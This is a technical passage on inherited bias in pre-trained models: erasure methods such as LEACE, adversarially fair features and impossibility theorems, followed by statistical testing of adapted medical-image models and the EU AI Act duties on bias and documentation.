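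The researchers also expect models fine-tuned from an unbiased base model to be "essentially unbiased", but they did not test this. They added the correction after instruction tuning, so no later training could undo it. In the biographies experiments, by contrast, the model could relearn the bias from the target data.

### Erasing group information from features

Another approach edits the features instead of the weights, so that the features no longer identify a person's group. Early versions subtracted a gender direction from the vectors of words that ought to be neutral, such as job titles.

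*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two such debiasing methods and concluded that they mostly hide the bias. The distances between the supposedly neutral words still reflected gender, so the gender information could be recovered from them. Suppose "nurse" has the vector (−1, −1), "receptionist" (−1, −0.8), "mechanic" (1, 0.8) and "engineer" (1, 1), where the first number is the component along the gender direction. Setting it to zero makes all four words look neutral. But "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "engineer", and a classifier that has seen a few labelled examples can use the second number to classify the rest.

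Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore let the data determine which directions to remove. Their method, iterative null-space projection, has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the features, and call its weights w.
2. Replace each feature vector x with x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w, which deletes everything that this classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered features and repeat, until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the larger group.

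After 35 rounds of mitigation on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating words with male and female associations fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

The neural network can succeed because the method removes only linear information. Suppose the men in a dataset have features (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and the women have (1, −1) or (−1, 1), all equally common. No weighted sum of the two numbers separates the groups, but their product is 1 for every man and −1 for every woman. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to remove nonlinear information too, by using the gradients of a neural network instead of the weights of a linear classifier to determine what to remove.

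Repeated projection may also remove more than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection kept linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds did, and it disturbed the relations between other words less.

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula for erasing linear information in one step. It rests on the fact that a linear model can't beat a constant guess if both groups have the same average features, and can beat it if the averages differ. For two groups, the formula amounts to

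x′ = x − d × [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d]

where μ is the overall average of the features, d is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. If two features have equal variances and the groups are equally large with averages of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the formula subtracts the mean of a person's two features from each of them. Someone with features (3, 1) gets (1, −1), and both group averages become (0, 0).

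This edit changes the features less than any other linear edit that equalises the group averages. It requires group labels for fitting, but not for use on new people. If labels are available for everyone, shifting each group so that its average matches the overall average changes the features even less.

Erasure can still fail among people with the same true label. Ravfogel and colleagues noted that a dataset might hide gender overall while a classifier could still recover it among the nurses. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this is more than bad luck. Suppose 20% of the lesions in group A and 40% in group B are dangerous, and that a linear score averages 1 for dangerous lesions and 0 for harmless ones in both groups. It gives no linear clue to the group once the diagnosis is known, but its overall average is 0.2 in group A and 0.4 in group B. In general,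 for such a score,

difference between group averages = (difference in the rate of danger) × (average for dangerous lesions − average for harmless lesions)

This is zero only if danger is equally common in both groups or the score carries no information about danger. So when the rates differ, removing group information across the whole population must either destroy the linear signal for the diagnosis or leave some of it among patients with the same diagnosis.

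He et al. applied LEACE to the features of four image models and tested it on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. With all four models, the erased attribute could still be detected among images with the same task label. Their variant equalises the attribute groups' average features within each label. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost to LEACE, and the erased attribute was about as detectable within each diagnosis as it was with LEACE. The study was about privacy, but choosing between LEACE and this variant resembles choosing between demographic parity and equalized odds.

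Linear erasure protects against bias only if developers keep the erased features fixed and train a linear classifier on them. Even then, it equalises average scores across groups but not the decisions made by applying a threshold to those scores. The averages are exactly equal only in the data used to fit the eraser.

### Adversarially fair features

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, wanted a guarantee that covers every classifier, linear or not. They imagine a data owner who sells features to companies that may ignore fairness or even want to discriminate. The owner trains four networks together:

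- An encoder turns each person's data into features.
- A decoder tries to rebuild the original data from the features and the group label.
- A classifier predicts a task label from the features.
- An adversary tries to predict the person's group from the features.

The encoder, decoder and classifier minimise

a × (task loss) + b × (reconstruction loss) + c × (adversary's score)

while the adversary maximises its own score. For demographic parity, that score is the share of group A it identifies correctly, plus the share of group B it identifies correctly, minus 1. Random guessing scores 0 and perfect identification scores 1.

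The best adversary's score is an upper limit on the demographic-parity gap of any classifier that uses the features. Suppose a classifier flags 50% of group B and 20% of group A, a gap of 0.3. An adversary could copy it, guessing "B" for everyone the classifier flags and "A" for everyone else. The adversary would be right about 50% of group B and 80% of group A, for a score of 0.5 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.3, and the best adversary scores at least that much. So if the best adversary scores only 0.05, no classifier that uses the features can have a gap above 0.05. But the owner can't be sure of having found the best adversary, and a weak one would make the features seem safer than they are.

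Madras and colleagues tested transfer on the insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, grouped by whether they were above or below age 70. They trained the encoder using a label for the patient's risk of death and froze it. They then trained small networks, with no fairness objective, to predict whether a patient had filed a claim for each of ten conditions.

The adversarial features gave the smallest equalized-odds gap (the sum of the two error-rate gaps) on seven of the ten tasks. Averaging the published results for each task gives a gap of 0.16 for these features, compared with 0.26 for networks trained directly on the records. Features from a model with a fairness penalty on its decisions averaged 0.23, hardly better than the 0.24 for features from a model without one. Correcting the features therefore reduced unfairness on new tasks much more than correcting the decisions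 did.

Age was still slightly detectable. A separate network predicted the age group from the adversarial features with 76.1% accuracy, compared with about 74% for always guessing the larger group. The theory also doesn't cover these ten tasks. For equalized odds, the adversary needs the true label, so the limit applies only to the task the owner trained on. All the patients also came from the same dataset, so the experiment did not test what happens when the population changes.

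### Two impossibility theorems

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no fixed set of features can guarantee fairness in general. A guarantee here means that any classifier built on the features is fair, even if the person building it wants to discriminate.

Their result for demographic parity concerns a change in the population. Suppose the features allow a classifier to flag lesions with an irregular border. At one clinic, 20% of the patients in each group have such a lesion, so the classifier meets demographic parity. A second clinic receives only patients with irregular borders from group A and only patients with regular borders from group B, so the same classifier flags everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

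The same proof applies to any classifier that doesn't assign everyone the same decision. Someone in one group always gets a different decision from someone in the other, and a population made up of people like those two has the largest possible gap between the groups. Features that guarantee demographic parity for every population would therefore have to make all decisions identical. Real populations do differ, though seldom so drastically. Lechner and colleagues give the example of a bank branch with 80 loan applicants from one group and 37 from the other, when the designer of the features had data on 10,000 people from the first group and 20,000 from the second.

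The theorem for equalized odds holds even if the population never changes. If two tasks differ and at least one has unequal true rates in the two groups, no features can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and also guarantee equalized odds on both.

To see why, suppose the features allow a perfect classifier for dangerous lesions and a perfect one for eczema. A guarantee covers every classifier, so the lesion classifier would have to meet equalized odds even if someone used it to diagnose eczema, and the eczema classifier would have to meet it for lesions. Here is a population that satisfies only half of this:

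| Per 100 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Eczema and a dangerous lesion | 12 | 36 |
| Eczema only | 8 | 24 |
| Dangerous lesion only | 8 | 4 |
| Neither | 72 | 36 |

The lesion classifier is a poor but fair test for eczema. In both groups, it flags 60% of the patients with eczema and 10% of those without it. The eczema classifier is an unfair test for lesions because it flags 60% of the patients with dangerous lesions in group A (12 of 20) and 90% in group B (36 of 40).

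Fairness in both directions would require the ratios between the rows to be the same in each group. Those ratios determine all four shares, so the two columns would have to be identical, and eczema and dangerous lesions would each have to be equally common in both groups. This contradicts the assumption of unequal rates. (Two tasks that are exact opposites, such as finding dangerous lesions and finding harmless ones, are a trivial exception that the formal statement overlooks.)

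An honest developer may still build a fair model despite the theorem, because a perfectly accurate classifier always meets equalized odds on its own task. But the company can't promise that nobody will misuse the features or use them carelessly.

### Approximate guarantees for unknown tasks

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by asking for less. They settle for approximate fairness, and only on tasks for which the features are informative. They describe the features with two numbers, both based on balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes so that guessing always scores 50%:

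- α measures how well the features reveal the group. The best possible adversary has a balanced accuracy of at most ½ + α/2.
- β measures how badly the features predict the task. The best possible classifier has a balanced accuracy of at least 1 − β/2.

If α is zero, demographic parity holds exactly, but equalized odds can still fail completely. Suppose half the lesions in each group are dangerous. The only feature is 1 for dangerous lesions in group A and harmless lesions in group B, and 0 for all others. It is 1 for half the lesions in each group, so it can't be used to predict the group. But a classifier that flags every lesion with a 1 finds all the dangerous lesions in group A and none in group B.

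That feature is also useless for finding dangerous lesions overall, with a balanced accuracy of 50%. Shen and colleagues prove that if α and β are both small, the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates must be small too, and that they shrink at least in proportion to the larger of α and β. Solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, gives the exact limit for each fairness measure.

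The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The population must not change between measuring α and using the model, so the guarantee doesn't cover the shifts in Lechner and colleagues' proofs. The features must predict the task well, but the company can't check this for a task it doesn't know about. Someone must also find an adversary close to the best possible one, since a weak adversary makes α look smaller than it is.

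Mitigation is also limited when the true rate of an outcome differs between groups. In the census data that Shen and colleagues used, 31.6% of one gender and 12.1% of the other had high incomes. Features that identified high earners perfectly would also reveal something about gender, and α could not be lower than 0.195, the difference between the two rates.

The table compares an encoder trained only to reconstruct the data with one also trained, without task labels, to make the two groups' features as similar as possible. The guaranteed limits are in brackets.

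| Census data, predicting income | Reconstruction only | Fair features |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy for gender | 84.6% | 57.3% |
| Balanced accuracy for income | 81.1% | 68.1% |
| Demographic-parity gap | 0.177 (0.692) | 0.029 (0.146) |
| True-positive-rate gap | 0.096 (1) | 0.038 (1) |

All the gaps are within their limits, but a limit of 1 on the true-positive-rate gap is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1. The income predictions also became much less accurate. The guarantees were more useful on computer-controlled photographs of objects, where the researchers treated colour as the group and made it independent of everything else, which real social groups rarely are. There, the limit on the true-positive-rate gap was 0.336 for predicting an object's shape and 0.106 for predicting the background colour.

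### Building fairness into pre-training

Both impossibility theorems assume that features stay the same for every task. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) avoids that assumption. It studies models that make predictions from tables, such as a bank's records of its clients. The user supplies labelled rows along with unlabelled ones, and the model predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. Its features for a new client therefore depend on the task and on the labelled rows.

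FairTFM learns fairness from artificial tables. At each step of pre-training, the procedure generates a table, picks one column at random to serve as the group, and divides it into categories. The network then predicts both the missing labels and the missing groups. A gradient reversal layer multiplies the training signal from the group prediction by −1 before it reaches the main network, which pushes the network towards features that do not reveal the group. Because any column can be the group, the network has to learn to hide whichever attribute the user marks. A bank, for example, would mark gender in its labelled examples but would not need to know the gender of new clients.

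Kenfack and colleagues tested FairTFM on 120 tasks from US census surveys and 12 from other datasets. On the survey tasks, its fairness gaps were 32% to 75% smaller than those of the strongest ordinary model of this kind, but it lost 2% to 11% in accuracy. The trade-off depends on how strongly pre-training penalises group information. With the strongest penalty, a probe recovered the group from the features with an AUC of 0.542, compared with 0.746 for a similar model without the fairness training.

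On income data from Alabama, with groups defined by gender, FairTFM was competitive with conventional models trained for fairness on each task separately. With groups defined by age, the conventional models balanced accuracy and equalized odds better. FairTFM is a small model, and its artificial tables may not reflect how real social groups relate to income or health.

Unlike an ideal upstream correction, FairTFM leaves some responsibility with the next developer. The bank still has to decide which attribute to protect and collect it for the labelled examples. If those examples include no women, the model has little basis for determining which information about gender to hide.

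## Testing an adapted model for inherited bias

No correction made before or during adaptation guarantees a fair model, so the developer has to test the adapted model. Comparing error rates between groups on held-out photographs shows whether there is a gap, but not whether the model inherited it from the pre-trained model. The comparison also misses any bias involving cues or people absent from those photographs. A published bias score for the pre-trained model can't replace testing, because such scores often fail to predict bias on the new task. For a fuller test, the developer can compare the model with others, edit its inputs, try it on groups missing from the photographs and refit its final classifier.

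### Comparison models

The developer trains two more models on the same target photographs. One starts from random weights, and the other from a different pre-trained model, ideally with the same network design but different pre-training data. Everything else should stay the same, including which layers the developer trains, so that the effect of freezing layers isn't mistaken for an effect of pre-training. All three models then classify the same test patients.

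| Downloaded model | Trained from scratch | Second pre-trained model | Likely source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | No gap | No gap | The downloaded model's pre-training |
| Gap | No gap | Gap | Something both pre-trained models share |
| Gap | Gap | No gap | The target data, with an effect that better features can reduce |
| Gap | Gap | Gap | The target data, the test labels or harder cases in one group |

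The last row doesn't rule out bias in the downloaded model, because the model may have learned the same bias in pre-training and again from the target data. The first two rows can also be misleading, since a model trained from scratch may show no gap only because it is inaccurate. The developer should therefore compare the models' overall accuracy before comparing their gaps.

Gaps can also differ by chance between two training runs that are identical except for their random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that even broad findings about a model can depend on the seed. Suppose five runs from the downloaded model give gaps of 4, 7, 5, 9 and 5 points, and five from the second model give 3, 6, 8, 4 and 4. The averages are 6 and 5, but the runs vary too much for that one-point difference to show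 that the models differ. A developer who had trained each model only once might have seen gaps of 9 and 3 points, or 4 and 8.

### Edited inputs

The next step is to change only the suspected cue, as Salman and colleagues did with yellow squares and chain patterns. The clinic could paste a ruler next to lesions photographed without one and count how many of the model's decisions change. Differences between patients can't explain the result, because each photograph is compared with its own edited copy.

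The edit itself might affect the model's decisions, so the developer should also test a blank strip of the same size. If the ruler changes 8% of decisions and the strip changes 3%, roughly 5 percentage points are due to the ruler. Running both edits on the comparison models helps trace the source. If the target photographs contain no rulers and only the downloaded model reacts strongly to them, pre-training is the most likely cause.

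This test can only find cues that someone has thought of, and some attributes are hard to edit cleanly. Darkening the skin in a photograph also changes the contrast between the skin and the lesion, which a fair model may need to use. In text, replacing "she" with "he" is easy, but the new sentence may be odd, such as "he is pregnant".

### Groups missing from the target data

If the clinic has photographed only adults, it needs pictures from another source to test the model on children. That source will also differ in cameras, lighting and perhaps diagnostic habits, so the clinic should get pictures of adults from it too.

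Suppose the model finds 88% of dangerous lesions in the clinic's own adult patients, 80% in adults at another hospital and 65% in children at that hospital. The rate drops 8 points between hospitals and another 15 between adults and children. The 15-point drop might reflect an inherited bias, or the model may have been trained on too few children's lesions at any stage to recognise them. The comparison models can help to separate these explanations, although a child with a missed cancer is harmed either way. If the clinic can't find any suitable pictures of children's lesions, it has no evidence about children and should say that the tool is for adults only.

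### Refitting the final classifier

Refitting the final classifier on balanced data helps show whether a gap comes from the classifier or the features. The photographs used for refitting must be separate from the training and test sets, so the clinic might use 1,200 for training, 400 for refitting and 400 for testing.

If a gap remains, the developer can fit another classifier to the same 400 photographs, using the downloaded model's features from before fine-tuning. A gap that appears with both sets of features probably comes from pre-training, while one that appears only with the fine-tuned features probably comes from adaptation. In fixed-feature transfer the two sets are identical, so adaptation can't have created a feature bias.

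Neither result is conclusive. The new classifier has 2,048 weights to fit to 400 photographs, so a gap may remain because of a poor classifier rather than poor features. Wrong diagnoses in the test labels can also create a gap that no refitting will remove.

### How many cases a test needs

All these tests depend on measuring error rates accurately, which takes more cases than many developers have. Suppose the model really finds 85% of dangerous lesions in group A and 80% in group B. The clinic wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap (80% power), using a test that would report a gap only 5% of the time if there were none (the 5% level). The number of dangerous lesions it needs in each group is approximately

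n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true-positive rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.16) / 0.0025, or about 900.

Harmless lesions don't count towards that number. If one lesion in five is dangerous, the clinic needs 4,500 test photographs per group, or 9,000 in total, but it has only 2,000 for both training and testing. The table shows what smaller test sets can detect, assuming two groups of equal size and a true-positive rate of 85% in the better-off group.

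| Test photographs | Dangerous lesions per group | Gap detectable with 80% power | Chance of detecting a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 27 points | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 16 points | 15% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 11 points | 26% |
| 9,000 | 900 | 5 points | 80% |

A clinic that tests a model on 400 photographs and finds "no significant difference" between groups has learned very little. Even if the model finds 34 of 40 dangerous lesions in each group, so the measured gap is zero, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −16 to +16 percentage points. The clinic can therefore report that it found no gap, but not that the model is fair.

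Claiming that the model is fair requires a different test. The clinic would first decide on the largest gap in true-positive rates it could accept, say 5 percentage points, and then check that the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and +5. If the true-positive rate really is 85% in both groups, the clinic needs about 1,070 dangerous lesions per group for an 80% chance of passing.

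Four groups make six pairs, and a standard correction for testing all six raises the required 900 cases to about 1,400. Comparing two models' gaps would take roughly twice as many cases as measuring one gap if the models' errors were unrelated. In practice it takes fewer, because both models tend to fail on the same difficult patients.

False-positive rates are easier to test when most lesions are harmless. Detecting a difference between rates of 15% and 20% also takes about 900 harmless lesions per group, but about 1,130 photographs per group would include that many. Testing with edited photographs requires fewer lesions too, because each lesion appears in both versions. Suppose an edit changes the model's result from flagged to missed for 6% of dangerous lesions and from missed to flagged for 1%, a net drop of 5 points. Detecting that drop takes about 220 dangerous lesions in total, but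 the clinic's 400 test photographs contain only 80.

Cross-validation would make better use of the data. The clinic would train the model five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the photographs, so that every photograph is tested once. This would give 200 dangerous lesions per group instead of 40, though the results would come from five slightly different models, not the one the clinic will use. The clinic could still reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more, so testing for smaller gaps would require data from other clinics.

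### What documentation supplies

The clinic also has to decide which cues to edit and which groups to worry about. The pre-training data would be the best guide, but the clinic usually can't see it. The clinic may not know whether the public dataset it uses for testing was part of pre-training. If it was, the results could look better than they should.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large AI companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The two averages aren't strictly comparable because the criteria and the set of companies changed, but several companies had stopped disclosing things they used to publish. Training data was among the least disclosed topics, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it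 reported.

A developer who can download a model may still be unable to find out what went into it. IBM scored 95 on the index, the highest score in its history, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are among the most influential, averaged 30. The index measures disclosure rather than fairness, so a high score means only that a developer has more information to check.

European law now requires companies to publish a summary of the content they used to train general-purpose models. On 7 August, AIAL, an Irish research group, reported in *Enforcement day is here!* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries and thought 20 models lacked one. Its later count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The group still found summaries that were vague, incomplete or hard to locate. In *Recommendations*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) advise companies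 to follow the official template closely and to mention the summary on the model's own pages.

Even full access to the training data would not show whether a model is biased. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers can't yet predict a model's biases from the make-up of its training data. For instance, a company that wants its image generator to reflect the real share of women in a profession can't ensure this just by matching that share in the training pictures. Documentation of the data can help whoever adapts the model decide which biases to test for, but they still have to run the tests.

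### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, divides responsibility between the companies that release general-purpose models and those that build "high-risk" systems, such as many medical devices and recruitment tools. It calls both "providers". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules.

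According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, companies that provide general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to developers who build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The information for developers must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Its minimum contents, listed on the Commission's *Annex XII* page, include the type and origin of the training data and how the company curated them, but not the results of bias tests or the share of each group in the data.

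Companies that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and other technical details, don't have to provide either set of documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. A developer who downloads an exempt model may therefore get only the public summary.

Many image models probably fall outside these rules. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. An encoder that only turns photographs into features would not normally meet the second condition.

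Developers who modify a general-purpose model rarely take on its provider's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then they have to document only their changes. For a model at the threshold of 10²³ calculations, a third is about 3 × 10²². Fine-tuning a model with a billion weights using ten passes through 2,000 photographs would take very roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ calculations, about a millionth of that. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

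Even a small modification can bring heavy duties if it changes what a system is for. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone who turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must then share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it clearly stated in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

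A supplier of a model for a high-risk system, such as a company that sells access to a chest X-ray encoder, must also agree in writing with the system's builder on what information and technical access it will provide. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

The builder of a high-risk system has the most direct duties on bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the builder must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures against them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the builder intends to use the system on.

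These duties concern datasets, but a model can inherit bias even when the target data are clean. The article does not specify whether "training data" includes the data that another company used for pre-training. If it does, the builder has to examine data it usually can't see. If it doesn't, the clinic could meet this requirement with its balanced photographs and still have a model with an inherited bias. The broader reading seems to fit the rule's purpose better, but only a court can settle this.

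Testing for bias often requires sensitive information such as ethnic origin. Article 4a of the EU AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, lets developers of high-risk systems use this information to detect and correct bias if other data would not suffice. Other developers and users of AI may do the same, but the article does not oblige them to test. Under its strict conditions, a developer must not pass the information to anyone else and must delete it after correcting the bias or when its retention period ends, whichever comes first.

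Those conditions make it harder to collect 900 cases per group, because clinics could not simply pool records that include patients' ethnic origin. They might instead each run the same model locally and share only totals, such as 34 of 40 dangerous lesions flagged, though very small totals could still identify someone. Deleting the group labels would also make it harder to repeat the test after the next update.

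The main dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The dates for older models and systems come from the Commission's FAQ and the amending regulation.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Apply since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
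| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

The duties in Articles 10 and 25 take effect on the dates for high-risk systems, so they don't apply yet. The clinic's tool would probably count as a medical device, so they would apply to it from 2 August 2028. Before then, the Commission may limit some of the requirements, including those on data, where product law already gives equal protection. Unless it is intended for public authorities, a high-risk system already on the market when its rules start to apply must comply only if its design later changes significantly.
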